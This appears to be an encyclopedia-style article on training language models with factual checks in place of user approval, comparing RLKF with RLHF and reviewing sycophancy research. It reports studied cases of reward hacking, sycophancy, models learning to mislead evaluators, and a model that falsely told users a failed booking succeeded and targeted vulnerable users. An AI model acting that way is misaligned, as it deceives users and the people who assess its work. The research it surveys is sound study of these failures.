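# Reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback: training language models on factual checks instead of user approval

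## Hallucination, reward signals and the training methods involved

Reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF) trains a language model by rewarding it for giving a true answer or for declining a question that lies outside what it knows. The more established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards answers that people prefer, and people can prefer a confident falsehood. Two separate 2024 papers named their frameworks RLKF, and other methods use the same idea without the name. "Knowledge feedback" has two meanings in this literature. Some methods give feedback on what the model knows, so "I don't know" can be the right reply for one model and wrong for another. Others check the reply against an outside source, such as a reference answer or a set of web pages.

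In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They told the model to give a date only if it knew it. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Four possible replies to the question are the true date, "3 July", "I don't know" and "sometime in autumn".

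A user who wants to send a birthday card will probably like an exact date most and "I don't know" least, but can't tell the true date from the false one. A paid annotator follows written instructions, which may ask for truthfulness, and has some time to look things up. If a search for the birthday of a not very famous researcher finds nothing, though, the annotator is in much the same position as the user. An AI judge, another language model that rates the replies, has the question, the reply and whatever it memorised in training. If it didn't memorise the birthday, it can rate little besides tone and specificity. A fact check that has the true date always ranks "3 July" last. How it ranks the other three replies depends on its rule. If it looks only for contradictions, it passes all three equally, including "I don't know", so someone has to decide how much higher to score an exact date than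 a vague but true answer or no answer.

### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Older work on translation and summarising instead checked a model's output against the text the user supplied. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) separates conflicts with that text from conflicts with facts about the world. For example, a summary conflicts with its source if the source places the Nile's origin in the Great Lakes region and the summary places it in "the mountain ranges of central Africa". RLKF addresses the second kind of error, such as a claim that the Eiffel Tower caused the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed.

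In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with either the supplied text or the model's training data, rather than with facts about the world. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games have taken place, they count the answer as wrong because it is out of date, but not as a hallucination. They draw this distinction because teaching a model to abstain prevents fabrication without adding knowledge, while supplying documents adds knowledge. This is a fair point about remedies, but their definition is hard to turn into a training signal because nobody can easily search a model's whole training data for each claim, whereas reference answers and web pages are readily available. The methods therefore fit better with a broader definition, in which a hallucination is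 a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The Tokyo answer is a hallucination in this sense. The two definitions also disagree less often than the dispute suggests because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a false statement could have no grounding in training data that was free of errors.

A model can give a false answer without lying. Lying means asserting something you believe is false in order to mislead, and a checker that reads only the reply cannot detect what, if anything, the model internally registered about the truth. Kalai and colleagues compare the usual case to a student bluffing in an exam, which is neither an honest mistake nor quite a lie. An answer can also leave out information without saying anything false. If someone asks for a date and the model replies "Sometime in autumn", a test that only looks for falsehoods will not penalise the missing day,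 even though the answer is of little use to the person who asked.

### From preferences to a reward

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. After this pretraining, it can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. The classic method for turning it into an assistant comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT.

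Their recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote good replies to prompts, and training on about 13,000 prompts made the model more likely to produce similar replies. At this stage the model learns by imitation, with no examples of replies to avoid.

Next comes the reward model, a model that gives an answer a numerical score. OpenAI's contractors, a team of 40, ranked alternative replies to the same prompt, and the researchers fitted the reward model to the rankings. For one pair of replies the standard loss, as given by Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is

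$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the reply the contractor chose, $y_r$ the reply the contractor rejected, and $r$ the score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between the scores into a probability that the contractor would choose $y_c$. If the chosen reply scores two points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes its score up relative to the rejected reply's. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. Truth affects the loss only through the contractors' choices. If they pick "3 July" over "I don't know", the loss trains the reward model to score "3 July" higher.

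Preference training does not necessarily make a model less truthful. Ouyang and colleagues found that on tasks such as summarising, where the reply should stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for the GPT-3 model it was trained from. But annotators can catch that kind of error by reading the supplied text, while errors about the world are harder for them to spot.

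### How the reward changes the model

The reinforcement learning itself is a loop. The model writes one or more replies to a prompt, a reward model or a checker scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring replies likelier and the low-scoring ones less likely. Then the loop starts again with other prompts. RLHF and knowledge feedback differ in the scoring and can share the rest of the machinery. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, who use a fact check as the reward, write the objective in the same form as RLHF does:

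$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi_\theta$, the policy, is the model in training, with adjustable weights $\theta$; $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it replies $y$ to prompt $x$.
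- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those prompts and over replies that the model itself produces.
- $r(x,y)$ is the reward, a single number for the whole reply.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the model's own replies. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they move apart.
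- $\beta$ sets the price of moving apart. The whole term $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL penalty.

To illustrate the effect of $\beta$, suppose the reference model answers the birthday question with the true date 10% of the time, "I don't know" 10% of the time, and a wrong date 80% of the time. The reward is 0 for a wrong date and 1 for anything else. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Wrong dates fall from 80% to about 35% with $\beta = 0.5$, and to below 3% with $\beta = 0.2$. This reward makes wrong dates less likely but doesn't teach the model the right one, because the true date and "I don't know" earn the same reward and the KL penalty keeps their original proportion, so they remain equally likely in both cases.

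Ouyang and colleagues pursued this objective with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Alongside the policy, PPO trains a value function, a network that predicts how much reward to expect. Each update depends on the advantage, which is the difference between the actual reward and the prediction. PPO also clips the update, which removes the incentive to shift a token's probability very far on one batch of replies. The value function takes up a lot of memory, and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that it is difficult to train when only the last token of a reply receives a reward.

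Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematics, does without the value function. The model writes a group of $n$ replies to the same prompt, and the advantage of reply $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and std is the standard deviation. If one birthday reply in four passes the fact check, with a reward of 1 against three zeros, its advantage is about 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four fail, there is no difference to learn from and every advantage is zero. (*OR Else* (2026) describes a small constant that prevents division by zero in such cases.) A question that the model always gets wrong therefore gives GRPO nothing to work with unless the model sometimes abstains and the reward favours abstention. There is another limitation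 for factual work: as *FIPO* (2026) explains, GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of a reply. One false sentence in a long biography can pull down the true sentences around it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is simpler than either. It needs no separate reward model and no new replies during training. It trains on pairs of replies, one chosen and one rejected. Its loss has the same form as the reward model's and raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline for both. The choices can come from people or from a fact check. For one comparison model, Chen and colleagues had the model write eight replies to each prompt and scored their factuality. Among the pairs whose lengths differed by less than 10%, they used the one with the widest gap in factuality.

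DPO in this form, like SFT, trains on a fixed data set, while PPO and GRPO train on replies the model has just written. The difference matters a good deal for hallucination, because the errors worth correcting are the ones the model makes now, and these change during training. A fixed set may target mistakes the model no longer makes. Demonstrations carry a further risk, since their writers may have stated facts the model never learned. Bang and colleagues cite an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning on new facts encouraged hallucination. Fresh replies take more work, however, because each one must be scored during training.

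RLHF also relies on older data than it seems to, because the reward model that scores its new replies is usually older. Most of the comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues used came from models at the supervised stage. As the policy moves away from the kind of text used to fit the reward model, the scores become less trustworthy, but training still optimizes for them. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective". Reward hacking occurs when a model raises the measured reward without doing what its designers wanted to encourage. Fact checks are open to it as well, since a model can avoid contradicting any document by writing something uninformative, such as "He was born on a day of the year". The KL penalty slows this drift but doesn't remove the incentive for it.

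### What each judge can see

User approval, annotator preferences, AI-judge scores and knowledge feedback differ mainly in the information the judge has. User and annotator ratings are easy to confuse because both come from people. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from OpenAI's customers, but contractors ranked the replies, and they describe the result as the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. For another of their comparison models, Chen and colleagues used a typical AI judge, a language model that rated the overall quality of each reply from 0 to 10.

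A fact check adds a reference against which to compare the model's answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a language model that grades answers to short factual questions by comparing them with the correct answers. These references can also be wrong. OpenAI had a third trainer answer questions on which two others had already agreed, examined the 5.6% of cases where the third disagreed, and estimated the data set's error rate at about 3%. Feedback on what the model knows also requires information about how that particular model performs on the question, which a reader can't get from a single reply.

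| Signal | Who or what judges | What the judge can see | What the signal measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approval | The person who asked | The reply and their own needs; usually not the right answer | Whether the reply satisfied the person at the time |
| Annotator preferences | Paid contractors, such as the 40 in Ouyang and colleagues | Alternative replies to someone else's prompt, written instructions, and whatever they have time to look up | Which reply the contractors thought better under their instructions |
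| AI-judge scores | A language model with a rating prompt | The prompt, the reply and its own memorised knowledge | How good the reply looks to that model |
| Knowledge feedback | A checker, which may be a program or a language model | The reply beside a reference answer or retrieved documents, or a record of how the same model does on the question | Agreement with the reference, or whether the question lies within the model's knowledge |

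## User approval as a training signal

The case for replacing approval with fact checks rests on three premises:

1. People who rate answers often can't tell a true one from a false one.
2. They reward other things instead, including agreement with their own views, confidence and detail.
3. Training makes a model do more of whatever its raters reward.

If all three hold, training on approval can make a model hallucinate more. But raters who usually prefer the truth would also teach the model to be truthful, so the outcome depends on how strong each effect is and on who does the rating. Most experiments have tested paid annotators, or reward models fitted to their choices. The best-known failure, an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, involved thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users.

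### How well raters spot a false answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Each evaluator received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 instead of $1.50 if they chose correctly. Even before reinforcement learning had changed the model, the evaluators got between 41% and 43% of cases wrong, when guessing would give 50%. Ten students who checked computer programs, with ten minutes for each, got 31% wrong. Three minutes is a short time to check a passage of that length, but most users who click a thumbs-up are also in a hurry.

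In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people prefer truthful replies to sycophantic ones, which tell users what they want to hear. They collected 266 common misconceptions and prepared two kinds of reply to a user who holds one. A truthful reply corrected the user and explained the error, while a sycophantic reply argued persuasively that the user was right. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair. They tended to choose the correction, though less reliably when the model Claude 2 rated the misconception as plausible. The experiment only had crowdworkers judge somebody else's mistake. Users who believe the misconception themselves have more reason to like the sycophantic reply.

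Sharma and colleagues tested similar pairs on the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. The reward model scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, although the sycophantic reply still won 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. The difference suggests that much of the preference for sycophantic replies in the first comparison was a penalty for terseness, since the bare corrections were one line long and the sycophantic replies were well-written arguments.

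### What raters reward

Misconceptions make up a small part of what people ask about. To see what annotators reward in more ordinary conversations, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic data set in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

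$$p(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if reply $B$ has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. The weight $\alpha_i$ is how much feature $i$ counts, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the reward model's loss. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model did. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a reply's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that probability.

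Counting agreement in this way is a problem because users are often right. If someone says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, a good reply agrees. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore used an AI grader to judge both the user's claim and how far each reply agreed with it. The grader matched human labels about 92% of the time. For each data set, the study calculated how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF the two shares were 35.5% and 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points, and the replies tied in the remaining comparisons.

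| Data set | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website for comparing models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The crowdworkers rewarded agreement mainly where the user was right, and the annotators behind Community Alignment slightly preferred replies that pushed back on invalid claims. The Chatbot Arena voters, the only real users of the three groups, favoured agreement most where the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Such claims differ from claims about dates and places, so the figure is only indirect evidence about hallucination, but it is a reason not to assume that findings about annotators apply to users.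 Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that when a data set is full of valid claims, agreement can be rewarded for good reasons and a model can still learn from the data that agreement is rewarded in general.

The evidence that people reward confidence and detail is thinner. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive (Hosking and colleagues, 2023) or verbose (Kabir and colleagues, 2023). A correct answer is usually better when it is clear and complete, so confidence and detail are not bad in themselves.

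Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation, and repeatedly challenged its answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The version instructed to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without extra instructions and 8.7% for a version instructed to agree. About 400 people then used one of the versions, either to discuss policy questions such as a four-day working week or to get comments on their emails. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary model.

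The participants rated a discussion of the four-day week, which has no reference answer, and never rated the TruthfulQA answers, so the result does not prove that users prefer falsehoods. They disliked the manner of an assistant that had instructions to disagree when appropriate. If that manner tends to accompany accuracy, training on approval will indirectly penalise accuracy, though a more tactful assistant might avoid the penalty.

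### From a preference to a trained habit

Even preferences as weak as most of these could have a large effect, because reinforcement learning does not simply copy the average rater. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among high-scoring replies. We can work through a case using the rule from the birthday example, in which training multiplies the probability of each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$.

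Suppose that 30% of a model's replies to a mistaken user agree with the mistake. A fifth of these are especially charming and score 2, while the rest score 0, so agreeing replies average 0.4. Corrections all score 0.5. With $\beta = 0.5$, the multiplier is about 55 for the charming replies, 1 for the other agreeing replies and 2.7 for the corrections. After rescaling, agreement rises from 30% to about 65%. Training can therefore produce a model that mostly agrees with the mistake even when raters prefer corrections on average.

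Sharma and colleagues found more mixed results. They used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N replies and the reward model picks one. As N rose to 32, the replies picked by the Claude 2 reward model became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat the mistake about the poet and to praise an argument because the user liked it. The model was already sycophantic when this stage began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

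In a harder test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions. The Claude 2 reward model picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would still have picked one about 25% of the time, because some misconceptions had no truthful reply to choose. This is close to a direct comparison of approval with knowledge feedback, although it tests the selection of replies, not training.

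Approval may not explain all factual sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats it as a failure of a useful ability, that of revising an answer in light of new information in the prompt. When the researchers removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy, the models also became worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources. On this account, a sycophantic model treats the user's word as stronger evidence than it is, and removing approval from the reward might leave some of the sycophancy in place.

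### A disputed experiment with annotators

Wen and colleagues went further than Sharma and colleagues by testing what happens to human judgment when a model is trained on approval. For the questions about long passages, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO, using one reward model that imitated human verdicts on such questions and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded passing each problem's two simplest tests, which roughly matched how their student evaluators checked code. They used 250 questions to compare each model before and after this training.

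Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 points on programming, while correctness barely improved. Evaluators also became worse at catching errors. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward model, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the Chatbot Arena one, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. The trained model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for one answer.

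In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results and found what they regard as major bugs. The training program cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of cases too little information remained to answer the question. The reward models saw no passage, so they could score how plausible an argument sounded but not whether it was true. When they reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer Llama model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passage for both the model and its judge, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased while correctness fell.

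The rerun covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. When Chandna and colleagues brought back the shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the choice of model or the reasoning step also mattered. *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* includes a reply from Wen's side, which argues that truncation is common in practice and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to read long articles.

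Chandna and colleagues are right that this is not a standard RLHF pipeline, and the original paper did not mention these conditions. The reported effects shouldn't be used to estimate what RLHF normally does. But the flawed setup resembles the question about Adam Kalai's birthday, where neither the model nor the judge knows the date, so the judge can reward only how convincing an answer is. Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

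AI judges can introduce a similar bias without any human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had language models turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into scoring rules, then trained a small Llama model with GRPO. Rules that emphasised the value produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rules that suppressed it. The effect was modest, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble. (The section on whole-answer verdicts covers an experiment in which an AI judge's reward raised hallucination itself.)

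### Training on users' ratings

Training on user ratings differs from training on annotator preferences because the model's input contains information about the person giving the rating. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the consequences in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which suits thumbs-up data because it learns from single replies labeled good or bad and doesn't need pairs of replies to compare.

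In one scenario, a user asks for help with a booking and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating when told about it. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, even though it had received the error message. In a therapy scenario, the researchers had only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice.

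Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove problematic conversations before training. In the booking scenario this stopped the lies, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the trained models and the original. These experiments show what models can learn from a sufficiently flawed rater, but not how common such raters are, because the ratings came from language models prompted by the researchers. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings don't represent real users in every scenario.

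*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that real users can attach to replies from the company's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The researchers took a million examples, raised the share of loved replies to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict the reaction. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three rewards at once, for helpfulness, safety and predicted love, and tested different weights for the predicted-love reward on live users.

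With a weight of 0.1 on predicted love, Love reactions rose by 9.7% compared with a model that had no such reward. With a weight of 0.3 they rose by 28%, but the helpfulness score fell further, and safety fell in both cases. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. With too much weight on love, the model started ending its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores, because users rarely respond to a refusal with a Love reaction. Han and colleagues warn that the signal mainly captures positive tone, and recommend separate checks of factuality and safety before a release. Their experiment confirms that training on real ratings amplifies what users reward, but it measured tone and reactions and doesn't establish that the model made more false statements.

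### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out its update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this to too much focus on "short-term feedback". According to its longer second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users and changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

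OpenAI had found each of these changes beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The company still considers the ratings useful, since "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong." It did not publish a version of the model trained without the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the shift they caused.

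User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided to launch the update. The small group of users who tried it liked it, and the automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it went with the users. Until then it had used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress, not to stop releases. It has since committed to treating hallucination and other behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch. The episode is good evidence that user approval can encourage agreeableness, but much weaker evidence about hallucination, because neither account gives a rate of factual errors.

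*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that tuning for warmth increased wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 11.0 points on prompts in which the user also stated a belief. The models were trained on a warm style rather than on ratings, but a warm style is much of what the Love reactions rewarded.

### Why approval is hard to replace

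Users can judge whether a reply addressed the question they meant to ask, whether the explanation was too technical, whether the tone suited someone who had just received bad news, and whether an accurate reply was far too long. A fact check measures none of this, and sometimes only the user knows it. Users' reactions also give some indication of whether they will return. Han and colleagues found that when the share of Love reactions on a person's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that they were still using the chatbot in the second week were 8% higher. This is a correlation, and people can return to a flattering chatbot too, but a fact check would not give a company this information.

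Preference training has also coincided with less fabrication. InstructGPT, the usual example, made up information about half as often as GPT-3, and Ouyang and colleagues found that it gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often. These figures compare GPT-3 with the finished model, however, so supervised fine-tuning accounts for part of the improvement. In the same paper, the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning made things up less often than the one that continued to reinforcement learning. The preference stage therefore seems to have undone some of the reduction in fabrication, although it made the model more popular with the annotators.

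This evidence doesn't support abandoning user approval as a training signal. In Sharma and colleagues' data, raters rewarded truthfulness, among other things, and crowdworkers usually chose the correction over the misconception. The problem is the cases where raters lack the information to choose well. Several methods try to supply that information while leaving the choice to a person or a model standing in for one.

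### Giving the judge more to go on

The most direct remedy is to show annotators the evidence. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations and write an answer that cites them. Annotators saw the quotations beside each answer and judged whether they supported its claims, which is quicker than researching the topic themselves. They preferred the best model's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on the Reddit forum that supplied the questions 69% of the time. The choice of sources remains a weakness, because Nakano and colleagues warned that a capable model could pick convincing quotations that misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

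*Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (Menick et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that had to support each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a document found by a search engine. Raters judged 80% of its answers to factual questions from Google users plausible and supported, and 67% of its answers to open-ended questions from Reddit. When the system declined the third of the questions on which its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to about 90% and 80%. But a quotation can support a false answer. When someone asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the advertising slogan, which a rater who checks only the quotation would have to pass.

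Both methods inform the human annotator, but the reward model that scores new replies during training can still lack the facts, as the one without the passage did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Sun and colleagues, in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), addressed this problem for models that answer questions about images. Annotators compared pairs of replies and marked the one that hallucinated more. The reward model then received extra factual information when it scored a reply, such as a human-written caption of the image or the correct option of a multiple-choice question. If a reply mentioned a dog, for example, the reward model could check it against a caption that described an empty beach.

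Sun and colleagues reported a 60% improvement over other methods on a hallucination test they built. Their approach makes it harder for the model to exploit gaps in the reward model's knowledge. But it needs a caption or correct answer for every training prompt, and a caption that omits a dog in the image could make a true reply about the dog look false. The approach falls between approval and knowledge feedback, because the reward model still predicts a human choice but now uses a reference to do so.

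Liang, Hu and colleagues instead changed when advice is rated. In *RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, they observe that a user who rates advice immediately is rating a prediction of how things will turn out, which the adviser can influence. A shop assistant who claims that a television has a feature it lacks will get a good rating at the time of sale and a worse one a week later. Their method simulates the consequences of the advice and shows them to the evaluator before asking for a rating. During training, language models played the customers in tasks that included shopping, choosing restaurants and selecting online courses.

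Models trained on immediate ratings earned higher satisfaction but served their customers worse. Models trained with hindsight gave more honest advice, and human participants in a separate study also did better with them. The advantage carried over to TruthfulQA and to HaluEval, a hallucination test. Hindsight fixes a problem that showing evidence does not, because some of what a user needs to know doesn't exist yet when the answer arrives. But it works only if a falsehood has consequences that the evaluator can notice. If a model wrongly says that Adam Kalai's birthday is in July, a user who sends him a card then may hear about the mistake, but one who puts the date in an essay probably won't, and will have no reason to take back the thumbs-up.

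## Feedback on what the model knows: the two original frameworks

Showing a judge the evidence makes it easier to tell whether an answer is true, but what a model should write when it has no good answer also depends on the model itself. Both 2024 papers that introduced the name RLKF therefore start from the knowledge boundary, the line between the questions a given model can answer correctly from memory and those it cannot. DeepSeek-V3 should have abstained when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, which lies outside its boundary, but a model that memorised the date should give it.

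### Being right and knowing the answer

*Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) sorts replies into four states, according to whether the model has a fact stored and whether its reply reflects that honestly. One of the paper's questions is who directed the 1996 comedy *House Arrest*, and the correct answer is Harry Winer.

| | The reply reflects what the model has stored | The reply does not |
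|---|---|---|
| The model has the fact | "Harry Winer" | A wrong name |
| The model lacks the fact | "I don't know" | An invented name |

Liang and colleagues count both replies in the right-hand column as hallucinations, but the causes differ. A model that has the fact can still get it wrong because it picks words partly at random, or because it builds on an earlier mistake in the same reply. RLKF adds no facts, so it can at most move replies from the right-hand column to the left.

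The scheme has no category for a lucky guess. If a model never stored the director's name but happens to produce it, the reply is true even though the model didn't know it, and a check against the correct answer would reward the guess. Needless abstention also fits the scheme poorly. A model that has stored the name but replies "I don't know" fails to report what it has stored, yet the reply contains nothing false about the film.

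### Why imitation can teach a model to guess

Liang and colleagues cite a 2023 Berkeley lecture by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The Decoder, an online magazine about AI, summarised his argument. Suppose a demonstration for supervised fine-tuning pairs a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with the correct answer, *Solo*. If the model learned this fact in pretraining, the demonstration trains it to report what it has stored. If it didn't, the demonstration trains it to give a title without any basis, a habit that leads it to make up answers to other questions. The person writing the demonstration can't avoid this problem, because they don't know what the model has stored.

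Schulman proposed using demonstrations to teach the model how to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. He thought this was feasible because language models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer, at least for simple questions. But he saw that the usual reward was unsuitable. RLHF relied on "what's convincing, what sounds right", and a reward model fitted to rankings predicts which of two answers is better but doesn't usefully measure how much better.

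Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument at length and pointed out a practical difficulty. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model sometimes produces, so a model that never writes "I don't know" will not learn to write it. He suggested first teaching the model to abstain sometimes, using demonstrations.

Several readers of Goldberg's essay were unconvinced. One pointed out that InstructGPT fabricated more after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model. Others argued that fine-tuning all of a model's weights can store the new fact in a demonstration, in which case the model learns the answer itself.

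The InstructGPT results are weak evidence against Schulman's proposal, because that reinforcement stage rewarded annotators' preferences and his proposal requires a reward that penalises guessing. Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new facts encouraged hallucination, which supports his claim about demonstrations. It was still unclear whether a better reward would fix the problem, and the two RLKF papers addressed that question.

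### Reading the boundary from inside the model

Liang and colleagues first tested whether a model's internal activity shows that it can answer a question. They took random passages from the English and Chinese Wikipedias and had GPT-3.5 write a question and answer for each. Five chat models from the Llama 2, Qwen and Ziya families, each with 7 to 14 billion parameters, then answered every question five times.

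The researchers scored the answers by consistency, meaning how closely they agreed with each other and with the reference answer. They treated answers scoring above the 65th percentile as correct and those scoring below the 35th as incorrect. A question counted as known if all five answers were correct and as unknown if all five were incorrect.

The next step used a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers and compares it with a threshold. The probe used the model's activity at the last token of the question, before the model began to answer, to predict whether the question was known or unknown. Its best accuracy exceeded 85% in most setups. The most informative numbers were the hidden states, which are the outputs of the model's successive layers. Accuracy rose quickly through the early layers and stayed high from the middle layers onward.

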